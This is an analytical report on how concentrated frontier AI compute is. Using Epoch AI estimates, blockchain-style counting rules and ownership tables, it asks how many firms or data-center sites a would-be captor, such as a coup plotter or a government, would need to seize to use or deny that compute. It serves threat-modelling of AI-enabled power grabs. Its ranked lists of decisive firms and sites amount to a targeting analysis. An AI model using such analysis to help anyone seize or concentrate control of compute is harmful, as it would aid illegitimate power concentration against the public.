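# How many facilities and firms a seizure of frontier AI compute would need to capture

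## What would be seized, and how are the targets counted?

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips specialised for training and running artificial intelligence models. Many of these chips are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and Google and Amazon also design their own. Owners install them by the tens of thousands in data centers, large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and nearby electrical substations. The research group Epoch AI attributes most of the world's AI compute to the "hyperscalers", the largest data center owners: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle.

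The compute behind the strongest AI models has few owners, which raises the question of how many firms or sites someone would have to capture to control it. Seizure here means taking control of compute against its holders' will, by force, legal order or a coerced change of corporate control.

The question comes from a worry about coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power, or keep it illegally, have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse and sometimes do. If AI systems could do the same work, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need anyone's consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which one country, one company or even one person holds almost all global power. The routes it lists include a "self-coup" by people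 already in office.

A ruler who wanted to stay in power permanently would have a reason to remove every independent source of advanced AI, because opponents with their own could still resist. Seizing the chips is one way to do that. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a milder version, in which a government monopolises computing resources and so in effect bans frontier training runs outside its own project, without literally nationalising any company.

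The number of targets does not depend on the premises, which readers may doubt, especially the premise that AI systems will replace soldiers and officials reliably enough to matter. The number is the same whether a government in a real emergency, a foreign army or a would-be dictator attempts the seizure.

### What the chips do

Training produces a model by having chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips exchanging results, so the connections between them matter as much as the chips do. Research experiments are mostly smaller runs that test an idea before a large run is started. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request needs only a few chips, so inference can easily be spread over many places.

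Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments. If that was also true in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total compute that year.

How much compute a captor needs depends on what they want to do with it. A captor who already has the weights of a strong model can run it on fairly few chips if it serves a limited number of users. Training the next model takes a large block of well-connected chips, and probably a good deal more compute for the experiments beforehand.

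### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ too much in speed for a plain chip count to be useful. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any chip's peak speed as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates H100e by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, then dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100.

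Take the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which runs AI work for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that by late May 2026 the campus had 100,800 of Nvidia's B300 chips, each good for about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

- 100,800 × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second
- 5.04 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 254,700 H100e

That is the increase Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives for the campus when its third and fourth buildings open, from 255,000 to 509,000 H100e. A chip slower than the H100 counts as less than one H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion such operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so 100,800 of them would equal about 66,000 H100e.

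H100e is a peak figure from a data sheet and leaves out memory, networking and idle time, so two sites with the same H100e could differ greatly in how well they can train a model. The chip numbers are also often estimates. Where a company has disclosed nothing, Epoch AI measures the cooling equipment in satellite images, uses that to infer the electrical power, and infers the number of chips from the power. It expects the power figure to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors of that size can easily swap two neighbours in a ranking of sites, but they are less likely to change a count from one to ten.

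### Who holds what at one data center

Several companies own, operate or use parts of the Abilene campus. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. According to a press report quoted by the technology writer M. G. Siegler, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site, and Oracle has agreed to lease it for 15 years. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) reports that the joint venture's construction loans came through JPMorgan Chase and that the plans include 300 megawatts of on-site power generation. Crusoe designed, built and manages at least the first two buildings, according to its lawyers at Paul Hastings (2024). Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*.

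A captor would get very different things from each of these parties. The chip owner has title to the hardware and can rent it to someone else once the contract allows. The operator's staff keep the buildings running. The landlord has a lease and a claim to rent. The power supplier can withhold electricity but cannot control what the chips compute. The chip user decides what the chips work on and normally has the model weights. Without the weights, a captor would have no frontier model to run on the chips.

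Outsiders can't always tell who fills which role. In a version of its database with 96 sites, Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 and a user for only 71, and it marks some of those entries as likely or speculative. Joint ventures make ownership harder to determine. Use can also be hard to assign, because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over that capacity and so could not move it to research, in which case a captor who took over only the developer could not move it either.

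### Forms of seizure

The most literal form of seizure is to occupy the buildings. The captor gets the hardware one site at a time and still has to find people able and willing to run it.

A legal order to a company, by contrast, can cover every site the company has within the government's reach, and the usual staff carry on under new instructions. The order might demand ownership, or only priority use of the chips. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure of a company as the far end of a continuum that includes milder controls such as compute licensing and priority access rules. For counting targets, the label matters less than who ends up deciding what the chips do.

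In a coerced change of corporate control, shareholders sell or directors resign under threat, while the company's contracts and chain of command stay the same. The targets are the few people with the votes, rather than buildings or firms.

A forced shutdown takes compute away from others without giving the captor any, which may be enough for a captor who only wants to deny it to rivals. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that on March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, that debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain, and that the attacks caused regional outages. Iran gained no compute from them.

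### The counting rule

Rank the targets from largest to smallest by their share of all compute: s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Choose a threshold θ. The count is the smallest k for which

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ ≥ θ.

The counting rule fixes a share and finds how many firms, counted from the largest down, are needed to reach it. Economists have long used the same ranking to calculate the concentration ratio, which is the combined market share of a fixed number of the largest firms, often four.

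This second use is familiar from blockchains, the ledgers that many computers maintain together for currencies such as Bitcoin. In 2017 Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization*, proposed the "Nakamoto coefficient", the minimum number of entities needed to reach 51% of a system's capacity. (The University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer* sets the threshold at more than 50%.) They proposed it because the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality, does not give a number of targets. In their example, capacity is distributed more unequally among a thousand currency exchanges than among ten miners, the operators whose machines add new entries to the ledger, yet an attacker might need 57 of the exchanges and only three of the miners.

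On a blockchain such as Bitcoin's, a majority is a natural threshold because whoever has most of the mining power can override everyone else. Holding 51% of the world's AI compute gives no comparable power. Srinivasan and Lee allow other thresholds in a "modified" coefficient, and for AI compute one has to derive the threshold θ from the captor's goal.

Suppose a purpose requires a share u of all compute, and let θ be the share the captor must seize. The count for use is the fewest targets that together hold enough compute for the purpose, so θ = u. The count for denial is the fewest targets whose seizure leaves nobody else with enough. If the remaining holders could pool their compute, θ must be more than 1 − u. When u is small, the captor therefore needs to seize little compute to achieve the purpose itself, but nearly all of it to prevent others from doing so.

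Here is an invented world with six sites, one million H100e in all, and three chip owners:

| Site | Compute (H100e) | Share | Running total | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 30% | 30% | Firm X |
| B | 200,000 | 20% | 50% | Firm Y |
| C | 160,000 | 16% | 66% | Firm Y |
| D | 140,000 | 14% | 80% | Firm X |
| E | 120,000 | 12% | 92% | Firm Y |
| F | 80,000 | 8% | 100% | Firm Z |

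Suppose a purpose requires 100,000 H100e, or 10% of the total. Site A alone has more than that, so the captor needs to seize only one site to use the compute for that purpose. To deny everyone else the same capability, the captor has to leave less than 10% outside its control. That means seizing five of the six sites, because the running total passes 90% only at site E.

If the compute needed rises to 500,000 H100e, the counts are nearly equal, at two sites for use (if the captor can link them) and three for denial. This is the blockchain case, where the threshold is half and the same number applies to both purposes.

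The number of sites a captor must seize to deny others a training run depends on whether networks can link distant sites for training. Suppose a run needs 250,000 H100e in one place, and only site A of the six is big enough. Seizing A alone then gives the captor the capability and denies it to everyone else. If the others could link their sites over long distances, the captor would have to seize A, B, C and D to deny it to them.

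### Firms or sites?

For the purpose that needs 100,000 H100e, the targets can also be counted by owner. Firm Y has 48% of the compute and Firm X has 44%. One firm is still enough for use. Denial requires seizing both, which leaves only site F outside, and site F is too small. Denial therefore takes two legal orders instead of five occupations, although the chips are in the same places.

Counting places can also give fewer targets than counting chip owners. Epoch AI defines a data center as one or more buildings near each other, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart, with a shared hardware owner or facility operator. In Abilene, a second project is being built for Microsoft on a site first planned as an extension of the OpenAI and Oracle campus. Epoch AI lists it separately, as *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. Someone counting places might well treat the two projects as one target, but a lawyer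 drafting orders to chip owners would need two orders.

The right unit for counting targets depends on the form of seizure. Srinivasan and Lee faced the same problem with Bitcoin. Its Nakamoto coefficient in 2017 was one when counted by countries with substantial mining capacity, because a crackdown in China alone would have hit most of the mining.

*Sybil Defense* (2023) goes further and dismisses such numbers for the main blockchains because the supposedly separate entities are known to coordinate. The same concern applies to AI compute, though discarding the count altogether seems too strong. Two firms under one government are separate targets for an army but much less separate for that government's courts. A firm with data centers in several countries may be unable to hand over all of them on one government's order.

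The denominator causes more trouble than the unit, because a site's share depends on the world total and the public map of sites is incomplete. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its site database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A site with 10% of the mapped compute therefore has roughly 4.6% of the world total. The gap matters little in a count for use, since a captor who needs one big site can find it on the map, but it makes a count for denial unreliable. Someone who took every mapped site would miss about 54% of the world's AI compute, or 21% if coverage is at the top of the range. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Even 21% of that older, partial total is 2.7 million, well above the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the time.

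## How few firms own the chips, and how few use them for frontier AI?

The public map of sites misses about half of the world's AI compute, but almost every AI chip appears in the sales figures of a few vendors. Epoch AI uses those figures to estimate how many chips exist and who owns them. It estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that five American companies owned roughly 70% of that. Two of the leading frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, owned almost none and rented nearly all the compute they used. A list of chip owners therefore differs from a list of frontier labs, and a captor might need either.

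### How Epoch AI gets from sales to owners

Nvidia made most of the chips, so estimating who owns them mostly means dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $115.3 billion from data center products, including $102.3 billion from computing hardware. Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among chip types with the help of Nvidia's comments to investors, then uses average prices to estimate how many chips of each type were sold.

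Nvidia regularly discloses what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies as a group, and since 2024 that share has been about half. Outside analysts have estimated how much comes from each company. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta did. Epoch AI averages such estimates and converts them into shares of data center revenue, which gives Microsoft about 21%.

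Epoch AI then compared the shares with the companies' reported capital spending. The analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, despite the AI building boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%.

Large customers also get discounts, so their money buys more chips. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys this many times as many chips as the average dollar:

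(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is one half and d is between 5% and 10%, the result is between 1.03 and 1.06, so Microsoft's 21% of the revenue corresponds to about 22% of the chips.

The other chips are easier to assign. Google owned all of its custom AI chips, called TPUs, through 2025, and Amazon owned its Trainium chips. Epoch AI assigns chips from China's Huawei to Chinese companies as a group. For chips from the American company AMD, it again relies on Omdia, which attributed about half of the units of AMD's main 2024 model to Meta.

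Two smaller owners have disclosed enough for a separate estimate. One is xAI, an AI developer that SpaceX has since bought and that is now called SpaceXAI. The other is CoreWeave, the largest "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave reported 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI estimates that it had about 781,000 H100e in operation, or 852,000 including chips awaiting installation. At typical rental prices, the chips would have earned CoreWeave about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion it reported.

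Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each input from its plausible range and calculates the result. Epoch AI reports the median as its headline estimate and the middle 90% of results as the range. For Google, the median is 4.98 million H100e, with a range of 4.25 to 5.85 million.

The weakest part of the estimate is how it divides Nvidia's 2025 sales among buyers. The analysts' estimates stop around the start of 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute that year as in 2024. The shares for most of the stock are therefore extrapolations, although Nvidia's disclosures about the group limit how far off they can be. Epoch AI also assigns ownership without strict legal criteria and lists some jointly owned chips under a single company.

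### Three firms for half, five for 70%

The five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100e. The figures below for the other four hyperscalers come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which took them from the same data. The shares assume a world total of 20 million H100e.

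| Chip owner | Compute (million H100e) | Share | Running total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 42.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 55.0% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 66.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 71.3% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 75.5% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 78.3% | 8 |

Three firms own at least 50% of the compute, and five own at least 70%. The number needed to reach 90% depends on owners that Epoch AI does not list individually. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, and a group labelled "Other" owns the remaining 17% or so. This group includes dozens of neoclouds, companies that buy their own chips, and research organisations. Tesla is one of the few members with a known figure, 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

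Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no unlisted firm should have more than about 4.3%. The seven firms in the table are 11.7 percentage points short of 90%. Even at 4.3 points each, it would take three more firms to close the gap, so reaching 90% would take at least ten firms.

The real number is probably much higher. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe put together. If so, those 15 have less than 4.3% combined. Together with the seven named firms and all of China, they would still have less than 88%. Reaching 90% therefore takes more than 20 firms, unless some large owners have been overlooked.

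The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, requires much less information about small owners. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so it would be 10,000 if one firm owned everything. The seven named firms contribute about 1,265, and the rest would add almost nothing if it belonged to many small firms. Even if all of "Other" were one company and all of China another, the index would be only about 1,570.

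An index of 1,265 is about what eight equal firms would produce (10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250). The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so by that standard ownership of AI compute is only moderately concentrated. But the index gives little weight to small owners, and a captor who wants to deny compute to everyone else would spend most of its effort on them.

### What the counts mean for a captor

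OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 11% of the compute then in operation if about 16 million H100e were running. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each owned more than 11% of the world total, so a captor who wanted as much compute as OpenAI used would need to capture only one of them.

For denial, the captor has to seize more than 89% of the compute. That would take about as many firms as seizing 90%, or at least ten and probably more than 20.

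The captor needs to seize far fewer firms if the remaining owners can't combine their chips. It then only has to seize the owners that could each match OpenAI's use alone: Google, Microsoft, Amazon and perhaps Meta, which had 1.72 million H100e in operation, almost the same as OpenAI used.

Combining chips from several owners is normal, though. OpenAI gets its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and a developer that lost its suppliers could try to rent from several smaller clouds. That would work better for experiments and inference than for one large training run. For a captor worried about rivals of every kind, the count above 20 seems more realistic than the count of four.

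### China, smuggled chips and the size of the errors

The China category is more important than its 5% share makes it look. It counts chips owned by companies based in mainland China, not chips owned by the Chinese state, and it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. It thinks most of these chips went through server assemblers and smaller Asian clouds, so its main figures probably include them under "Other".

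Including the smuggled chips, Chinese companies would have between 1.3 and 2.6 million H100e, or 6.5% to 13% of the world total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the compute delivered since 2022 at about 10% and the US share at 72%. Those shares are based on where the chips ended up rather than who owns them, but 10% is in the middle of the range for Chinese companies.

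If the Chinese government could make its companies pool their chips, China might match OpenAI's compute of late 2025. An American captor could therefore use legal orders to take all five hyperscalers and still leave China able to assemble a fleet of that size. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents from Oracle, for example, and that compute counts as Oracle's.

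The error ranges hardly affect the number of firms needed to reach 50%. If Google had only 4.25 million H100e, the bottom of its range, the top three would still have 51% of 20 million. The shares are also more reliable than the amounts because the errors are correlated. An overestimate of Nvidia's total sales inflates the estimate for every buyer.

The count for 70% is much less certain, because the top five exceed that threshold by only about one point. Epoch AI's data page gives their share as 71%, but one of its newsletters gives it as "about two-thirds". If two-thirds is right, the captor would also need a sixth firm, CoreWeave. The estimates also leave out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI says the two make far fewer of these chips than Google and Amazon make of theirs, so including them would probably raise the hyperscalers' share only slightly.

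### What changed in 2026

The 71% figure stops at December 2025 because Epoch AI had not finalised its data for early 2026. Since then at least two companies have been moving up the list of owners.

SpaceX is one. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its two large sites near Memphis, Tennessee, had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, more than Oracle held in total at the end of 2025. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, the financial writer Matthew Klein (2026) now counts SpaceX as the sixth listed hyperscaler. He puts the six companies' combined capital spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026.

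The other is Anthropic, which has begun to buy chips as well as rent them. It ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUv7 chips through Broadcom, which helps design and supplies them. Epoch AI estimates that the gigawatt of capacity planned for 2026 would take about 600,000 of these chips. At roughly 2.3 H100e each, that is about 1.4 million H100e. According to Klein, Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it was developing its own data center infrastructure, partly to depend less on cloud companies. If the deliveries go to plan, Anthropic will own about as much compute as SpaceX did in mid-2026.

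These additions matter less than they would have a year earlier, because the total has also grown. Vendors sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, cumulative sales would reach about 31 million H100e by mid-2026, and 1.4 million would be less than 5% of that total.

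*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a larger world total of about 44 million H100e. It reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database had about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. But 31 million seems the safer figure, because the 27% is hard to reconcile with the 46% coverage that Epoch AI gave for its database in December, and Liang's count includes sites under construction.

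### How much the frontier labs use

To find out how much compute is actually working on frontier AI, one has to estimate what the labs use, whether they own it or rent it. Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025:

| Frontier lab | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
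| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% |

The estimates vary considerably in quality. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that to compute using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate. The figure for SpaceXAI is also fairly reliable because SpaceX has published chip numbers for its sites.

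Anthropic's figure is less reliable. It starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a number from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors about a competitor. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was also only about 42% of OpenAI's, and 42% of OpenAI's compute would be 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Anthropic's cheaper chips may explain part of the gap, or growth late in the year that the annual bill hardly reflects.

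For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips. It first reduces the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned to 3.42 million in operation, to allow for the time it takes to install new chips. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

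- 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%
- 3.42 million × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Epoch AI says the 35% and 57% figures involve a lot of guesswork. Its estimate for Meta does too, because Meta uses perhaps half of its AI compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show its users.

### Did the labs use less than half of the world's compute?

The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of the 20 million that vendors had sold. Their share of operating chips was higher, because some of the chips sold were still in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating stock at about 16 million if chips start running one quarter after sale, and about 12 million if they take two.

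The labs' share of the 16 million in operation is 38%. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the labs' total is probably between about 5.2 and 7.5 million, still less than half.

With a total of 12 million H100e, the labs' share would be about 47%. That total assumes a longer delay than the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which assume about one quarter. The longer delay would leave both companies with fewer working chips and lower their labs' use to about 1.26 million and 0.84 million H100e respectively, bringing the total used by all the labs to about 5.6 million. Without this adjustment the share would be 51%, but the calculation would mix two different delays.

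The labs therefore probably used less than half, though only slightly less if installation was slow. The hyperscalers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which Epoch AI thinks could add up to five percentage points.

The rest of the compute has many uses. Google and Meta run large recommendation systems, which bring in much of their advertising revenue. Cloud companies rent chips to smaller AI developers and to firms that run freely downloadable models. Other chips are used for work on images, biology or robotics.

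A captor who controlled all five labs would have left about 10 million working H100e in other uses, nearly six times what OpenAI had. The captor would hold the weights of the strongest models but could not stop the chip owners from supplying a new competitor. The competitor would still need a good model and people able to improve it, so the remaining chips are more a long-term problem for the captor than an immediate one.

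### Why the labs' share is likely to rise

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and their share kept rising because their compute grew 33% faster than the total, as OpenAI's did in 2025, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

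The spending so far fits the first part of that path. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 was $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with about threefold for OpenAI.

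The later part is much less certain. Other customers hold a lot of the remaining compute under long contracts, and the labs would have to outbid them or wait. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026. Once the labs use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production does. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold annual growth would then require investment to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion. It thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up growth across the whole economy.

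As the labs' share of the world's compute rose, seizing them would become a more effective way to deny compute to others. If OpenAI and Anthropic did reach 80%, a captor who took both would leave everyone else with only a fifth.

### Who rents from whom

Epoch AI's documentation and company filings give a rough map of the labs' suppliers. The amounts below are in H100e.

| Frontier lab | Chip owners it relies on | Known amounts |
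|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; newer deals with Google and Amazon | About 250,000 from Oracle in Abilene, September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave since 2026 | About 470,000 at Amazon's Indiana campus, end of 2025; about 280,000 at SpaceX's Colossus 1, from 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google also agreed to rent about 280,000 from SpaceX from October 2026 |
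| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta; also Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius | About 90,000 rented at the end of 2025, possibly none |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX; some rented capacity, probably including Oracle's | About 554,000 at the two Colossus sites, end of 2025 |

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent compute from SpaceX, even though the two compete. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, which is about 38% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX probably supplies a smaller share of Anthropic's compute than that, since Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price.

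SpaceX also rents chips to Google, for $920 million a month, and to the AI startup Reflection. Google rents chips to Anthropic and Meta. Seizing SpaceX would therefore affect SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Google, and seizing Google would affect at least three frontier labs.

Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds and rents some of it out to its own customers. It is almost certainly the customer that accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so an OpenAI job in Microsoft's cloud might run on CoreWeave's chips. A captor who took over Microsoft would get the contract for those chips but not the chips themselves.

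### Which owners supply half of each lab's compute?

A lab that lost half its compute would be in serious trouble but could probably keep working. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so losing half would have returned it to its level of about six months earlier. Half is still a useful threshold for testing how much each lab depends on a few owners.

For three of the labs, seizing the chips of a single owner would capture more than half of the lab's compute. Google DeepMind depends on Google, and SpaceXAI got about 87% of its compute from the two Colossus sites at the end of 2025. Meta's lab got about 90% from Meta itself. Meta's publicly reported rental deals would eventually cost it $7 billion to $8 billion a year, enough to rent about 640,000 H100e at 2025 prices. Even if Meta's lab used all of that, the roughly 890,000 H100e it already got from Meta would be more than half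 of its compute.

Amazon alone may have supplied half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Half was about 600,000 H100e, and the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 470,000. An Amazon site in Mississippi had about 200,000 more, and Epoch AI thinks it likely, but not certain, that Anthropic was the only user. Counting both sites, Amazon supplied about 56% of Anthropic's compute. Counting only Indiana, it supplied 39%, plus an unknown amount from other chips that Anthropic rented from Amazon. Seizing both Amazon's and Google's chips would almost certainly have captured at least half of Anthropic's compute.

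By mid-2026 Anthropic had added SpaceX and CoreWeave as compute suppliers, and Amazon had added about 200,000 H100e in Indiana. Epoch AI has no total for Anthropic's compute at that date, so Amazon's share of it could be more or less than half.

Capturing half of OpenAI's compute would have meant seizing chips from one or two owners. Half was about 870,000 H100e, more than CoreWeave's whole operating fleet. Oracle owned just over a million, but some of those chips were not yet running and others served different customers. Only Microsoft was large enough to have supplied half by itself. Epoch AI's estimate does not divide OpenAI's compute among its suppliers, so it is unclear whether Microsoft did. If Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supplied nearly all of it, the largest two of them must have supplied about two-thirds or more, so two owners would have been enough to reach half.

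A captor would need four to six firms to halve the compute of all five labs. It would need Google, Meta, SpaceX and at least one of OpenAI's suppliers, and it might also need Amazon and a second OpenAI supplier. If OpenAI's two largest suppliers are Microsoft and Oracle, the six are the companies Klein counts as the listed hyperscalers.

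## How few sites can train a frontier model?

A list of owners doesn't show where the chips are, which matters a great deal for training because a large run needs hundreds of thousands of chips constantly exchanging data. In late November 2026, probably only five sites were large enough to train a frontier model within 100 days. A captor would need just one of them to train a model, but would need all five to stop everyone else from training one, and many more if developers can link distant sites.

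### Estimating compute from cooling equipment

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and its own earlier research, then buys satellite images of them. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Permits provide some details missing from the images. A site with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators.

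The cooling units are the most useful evidence, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the units can remove. From that, Epoch AI calculates the IT power, which is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

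Epoch AI then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking. If the company hasn't disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

The different kinds of evidence about SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis are broadly consistent. The company's stock market filing described two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia chips each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, those 440,000 chips come to 1.11 million H100e, the figure Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives for June. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900, fairly close to the final estimate of 946 megawatts.

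Few sites have strong evidence for their compute and opening date. For sites that have at some time been the largest, Epoch AI expects its compute estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and its estimated opening date to be within three months. For other sites, its margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months.

Larger mistakes happen when the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for those of cooling towers, which remove much more heat. Their estimate came to 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings pose a different problem because they have no obvious fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of chips.

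### How much of the world's compute is on the map?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that the hub's 13 sites held 15% of AI compute, about 2.5 million of 15 million H100e, which leaves about 85% at sites the hub did not cover. TechSpot reversed these shares, reporting that facilities too obscure to appear in any database accounted for about 15% of AI compute in November 2025.

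Coverage has risen since, largely because the researchers added more sites. It was 26% in March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% in September, across 86 sites, and it was 46% in December.

The 27% coverage that Liang reported for July doesn't fit this series. Globaia's (2026) copy of the September site data totals 13.9 million H100e. At 44% coverage, that implies a world total of 32 million, about a quarter less than Liang's figures imply, but the world's compute can't have shrunk over the summer. Liang's total for the mapped sites is plausible for July, so the 27% is probably the mistake. It is close to the coverage figure for March, when the database was much smaller.

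The 32 million figure is also close to the estimate of about 31 million from chip sales, but this is a weak check because Epoch AI uses the same sales data to calculate coverage.

By late November, Epoch AI had mapped 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, about 2.4 gigawatts more than in September. If the added chips are as efficient as those in Abilene, the mapped total is now about 17 million H100e. Dividing by the estimated coverage of 46% gives a world total of about 37 million. Both totals are rough, and the 90% range for coverage implies a world total between 22 and 57 million.

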